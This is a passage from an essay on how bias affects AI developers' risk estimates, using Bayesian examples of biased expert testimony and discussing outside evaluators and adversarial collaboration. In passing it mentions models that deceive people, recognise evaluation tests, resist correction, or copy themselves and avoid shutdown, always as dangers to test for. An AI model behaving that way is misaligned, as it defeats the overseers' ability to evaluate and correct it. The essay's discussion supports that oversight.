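His estimate nearly doubles, although he still thinks he is probably unbiased. But he can calculate this only because he has a view about the direction and size of the distortion. Vavova points out that people can't correct for an influence if they don't know how it has affected them. A developer who suspects his fascination exaggerates AI's power as much as it hides the danger should be less sure of his estimate, but he can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

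### Objections to debunking

A common objection to debunking arguments is that they undermine too many beliefs. *Not So Irrelevant*, an article on how social identity affects belief, describes the worry that if people had to revise every belief with an irrelevant influence behind it, they would have to doubt their dearest religious, moral and political convictions. Some critics of AI developers would have to doubt their views too, because they became suspicious of technology companies through their teachers, their friends or a bad experience at work, none of which bears on how likely a superintelligence is to escape control.

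Vavova answers that people need a specific reason to think they are mistaken before doubting their beliefs. They don't have to prove first that they are reliable. If they did, they would have to set aside everything they believed, and they would have nothing left to check it with. This answer stops the doubt from spreading to every belief. It also means that a critic needs grounds for thinking a developer is probably biased, since anyone could be.

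White's example of the baby suggests a different objection. A child who loves computers spends thousands of hours with them and learns how programs work and fail. Decades later, some of her beliefs about AI result from that early love, and some are knowledge she would not otherwise have. Hinton's attachment to neural networks kept him in an unpopular field for decades, and what he learned there let him see why it mattered that engineers can copy a model's weights.

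Fascination can affect an estimate through both knowledge and wishes. Suppose a developer would have put the risk at 10 percent if she had no early interest in computers. What she learned because of that interest justifies lowering the figure to 7 percent, and her longing for AGI lowers it further to 5. A critic who compares her with less fascinated colleagues will see a five-point gap and may blame all of it on longing, although three of those points reflect what she knows. A defender who attributes the whole gap to her expertise will overlook the two points that come from longing.

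The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Early programming teaches a person a lot about software but rather little about whether governments would notice a takeover in time. If her low estimate of the risk depends mainly on what governments would notice, a critic has more reason to suspect that her wishes influenced it. Vavova's rule also limits how she can defend her estimate. She can't argue that her childhood was good training because it led her to see that AI is safe. But she can point to evidence that doesn't depend on whether AI is safe, such as her record of predicting how models behave.

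### How much a biased expert's word is worth

When people can't check a developer's reasons, they can still work out how much his word should move them. Suppose that the risk is either low or high and that a listener thinks each is 50 percent likely. An unbiased expert says "low" with probability 0.9 if the risk is low and 0.2 if it is high. If the expert says "low", Bayes' rule gives:

P(low risk | "low") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82 percent

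Suppose a low risk and a high risk are equally likely at the outset. An expert who is inclined to reassure says "low" with probability 0.98 if the risk is low and 0.6 if it is high. His saying "low" therefore makes a low risk only 62 percent likely. His saying "high" makes a high risk 95 percent likely, because he rarely says it when the risk is low. With an expert equally inclined to exaggerate, "high" makes a high risk only 62 percent likely, and "low" makes a low risk 95 percent likely.

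| Expert | Chance of saying "low" if risk is low | Chance of saying "low" if risk is high | After "low", probability that risk is low | After "high", probability that risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 89% |
| Inclined to reassure | 0.98 | 0.6 | 62% | 95% |
| Inclined to exaggerate | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% | 62% |

In this example, bias makes a reassurance weaker evidence of safety, but doesn't make it evidence of danger. A listener who hears the reassuring expert say "low" should still think a low risk somewhat more likely than before. If the expert would say "low" whatever the facts, the listener should stay at 50 percent. People who argue that a company's denials prove it has something to hide are mistakenly treating a biased reassurance as evidence of danger.

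Critics could be right to treat a company's reassurance as evidence of danger if the company is more likely to offer one when it has a problem. Suppose it issued a reassurance 50 percent of the time when the risk was low and 90 percent of the time when the risk was high. Its reassurance would then reduce the probability that the risk was low from 50 percent to 36 percent. To use this argument, a critic would have to know how often the company says nothing when the risk is low.

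The direction of a developer's bias matters as much as its existence. If a listener thinks a fascinated developer is equally likely to be biased toward reassurance or exaggeration, then whichever answer the developer gives is 69 percent likely to be true. That answer is weaker evidence than an unbiased expert's, but it still moves the listener toward what the developer said. Amodei's 25 percent is an example of uncertainty about the direction of bias. His figure deserves more weight as a warning than the same figure from a neutral colleague if enthusiasm makes him play down danger, and less if the hype thesis is true of him. A critic who makes both accusations has to say which effect is larger before discounting the figure.

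An impartial person who knows little about AI can also be a worse guide than a biased expert. Someone with no stake in AI and only a vague understanding of it might say "low" with probability 0.6 if the risk is low and 0.5 if it is high. Hearing "low" from that person makes a low risk 55 percent likely, compared with 62 percent when the biased expert says it. A newspaper would leave its readers worse informed if it replaced every developer it quotes with an impartial person who knew nothing about the subject.

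Asking more experts who share an inclination helps less than it appears to. If two reassuring experts made independent errors, hearing "low" from both would raise the probability that the risk is low to 73 percent. But colleagues who share an office, an employer and a lifelong dream are likely to make the same mistakes, and if they do, the second expert's answer adds almost no information.

### When outsiders cannot see the evidence

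The advice to judge arguments and ignore motives works badly when the evidence is inside a company. Outsiders usually can't run an unreleased model, read its training records or find out which safety tests a company tried and abandoned. Much of the evidence about whether a model deceives people is of this kind. A developer could reasonably say that the published arguments leave out some of the evidence, and that the public should listen to the people who have seen the rest. The public then has to rely on the judgement of people who have wanted AGI for most of their lives and whose companies profit from it. Their motives matter because they affect how far to trust reports that nobody else can check.

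Companies can reduce this need for trust by publishing their test results, including the failures, which turns part of their testimony into an argument that others can examine. Announcing the tests beforehand makes it harder to drop the ones that go badly. Disclosing who owns shares, or who has wanted to build AGI since childhood, helps much less. Listeners learn that there may be a bias but not how large it is, and the disclosure may have side effects. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

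Companies also have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help real attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who can inspect such evidence without publishing it. This is a partial solution, because the public would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would have less to gain from a reassuring answer than the companies do.

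On the earlier figures, after the reassuring expert has said "low", a second, equally reassuring colleague would raise the probability that the risk is low from 62 to at most 73 percent. An unbiased evaluator would raise it to 88 percent by also saying "low", or reduce it to 17 percent by saying "high", so the company's reassurance would do little to offset a bad report.

This assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of the company's. They won't be if the company's staff choose which records the evaluator sees, or if both rely on a test that the model has learned to recognise. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return next year also has a motive to soften its criticism. The commitments would therefore be worth more if evaluators could look at things the company hadn't thought to show them, publish criticism without its approval, and be paid by someone else. The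 commitments are also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement just when an evaluator found something serious. Evaluators may have inclinations of their own, since people who choose to look for dangers in AI are probably more worried than most.

People with opposite inclinations can check one another. If the reassuring expert says the risk is low and the exaggerating one says it is high, as both usually would, their statements cancel out and the listener's probability that the risk is high stays at 50 percent. Television debates between an optimist and a pessimist have roughly this effect. If both experts say the risk is high, and their errors are independent, that probability rises to about 97 percent. Their agreement is so informative because at least one of them has gone against his inclination.

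Opponents can agree on particular facts more easily when they work together, an approach the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. An enthusiast and a critic could design a test of whether a model resists correction, write down beforehand what each result would mean, and publish the outcome together. The enthusiast would object to a test that any model would fail, and the critic to one that any model would pass. Each would also look for evidence the other did not want to find, which protects readers from omissions they could not detect themselves.

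The Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried and unworried forecasters worked in a similar way. The two groups agreed on a warning sign, an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and an evaluator with full access could look for it. No evaluator can measure the probability that superintelligence would then kill everyone, so any single figure for p(doom) will still depend partly on judgement.
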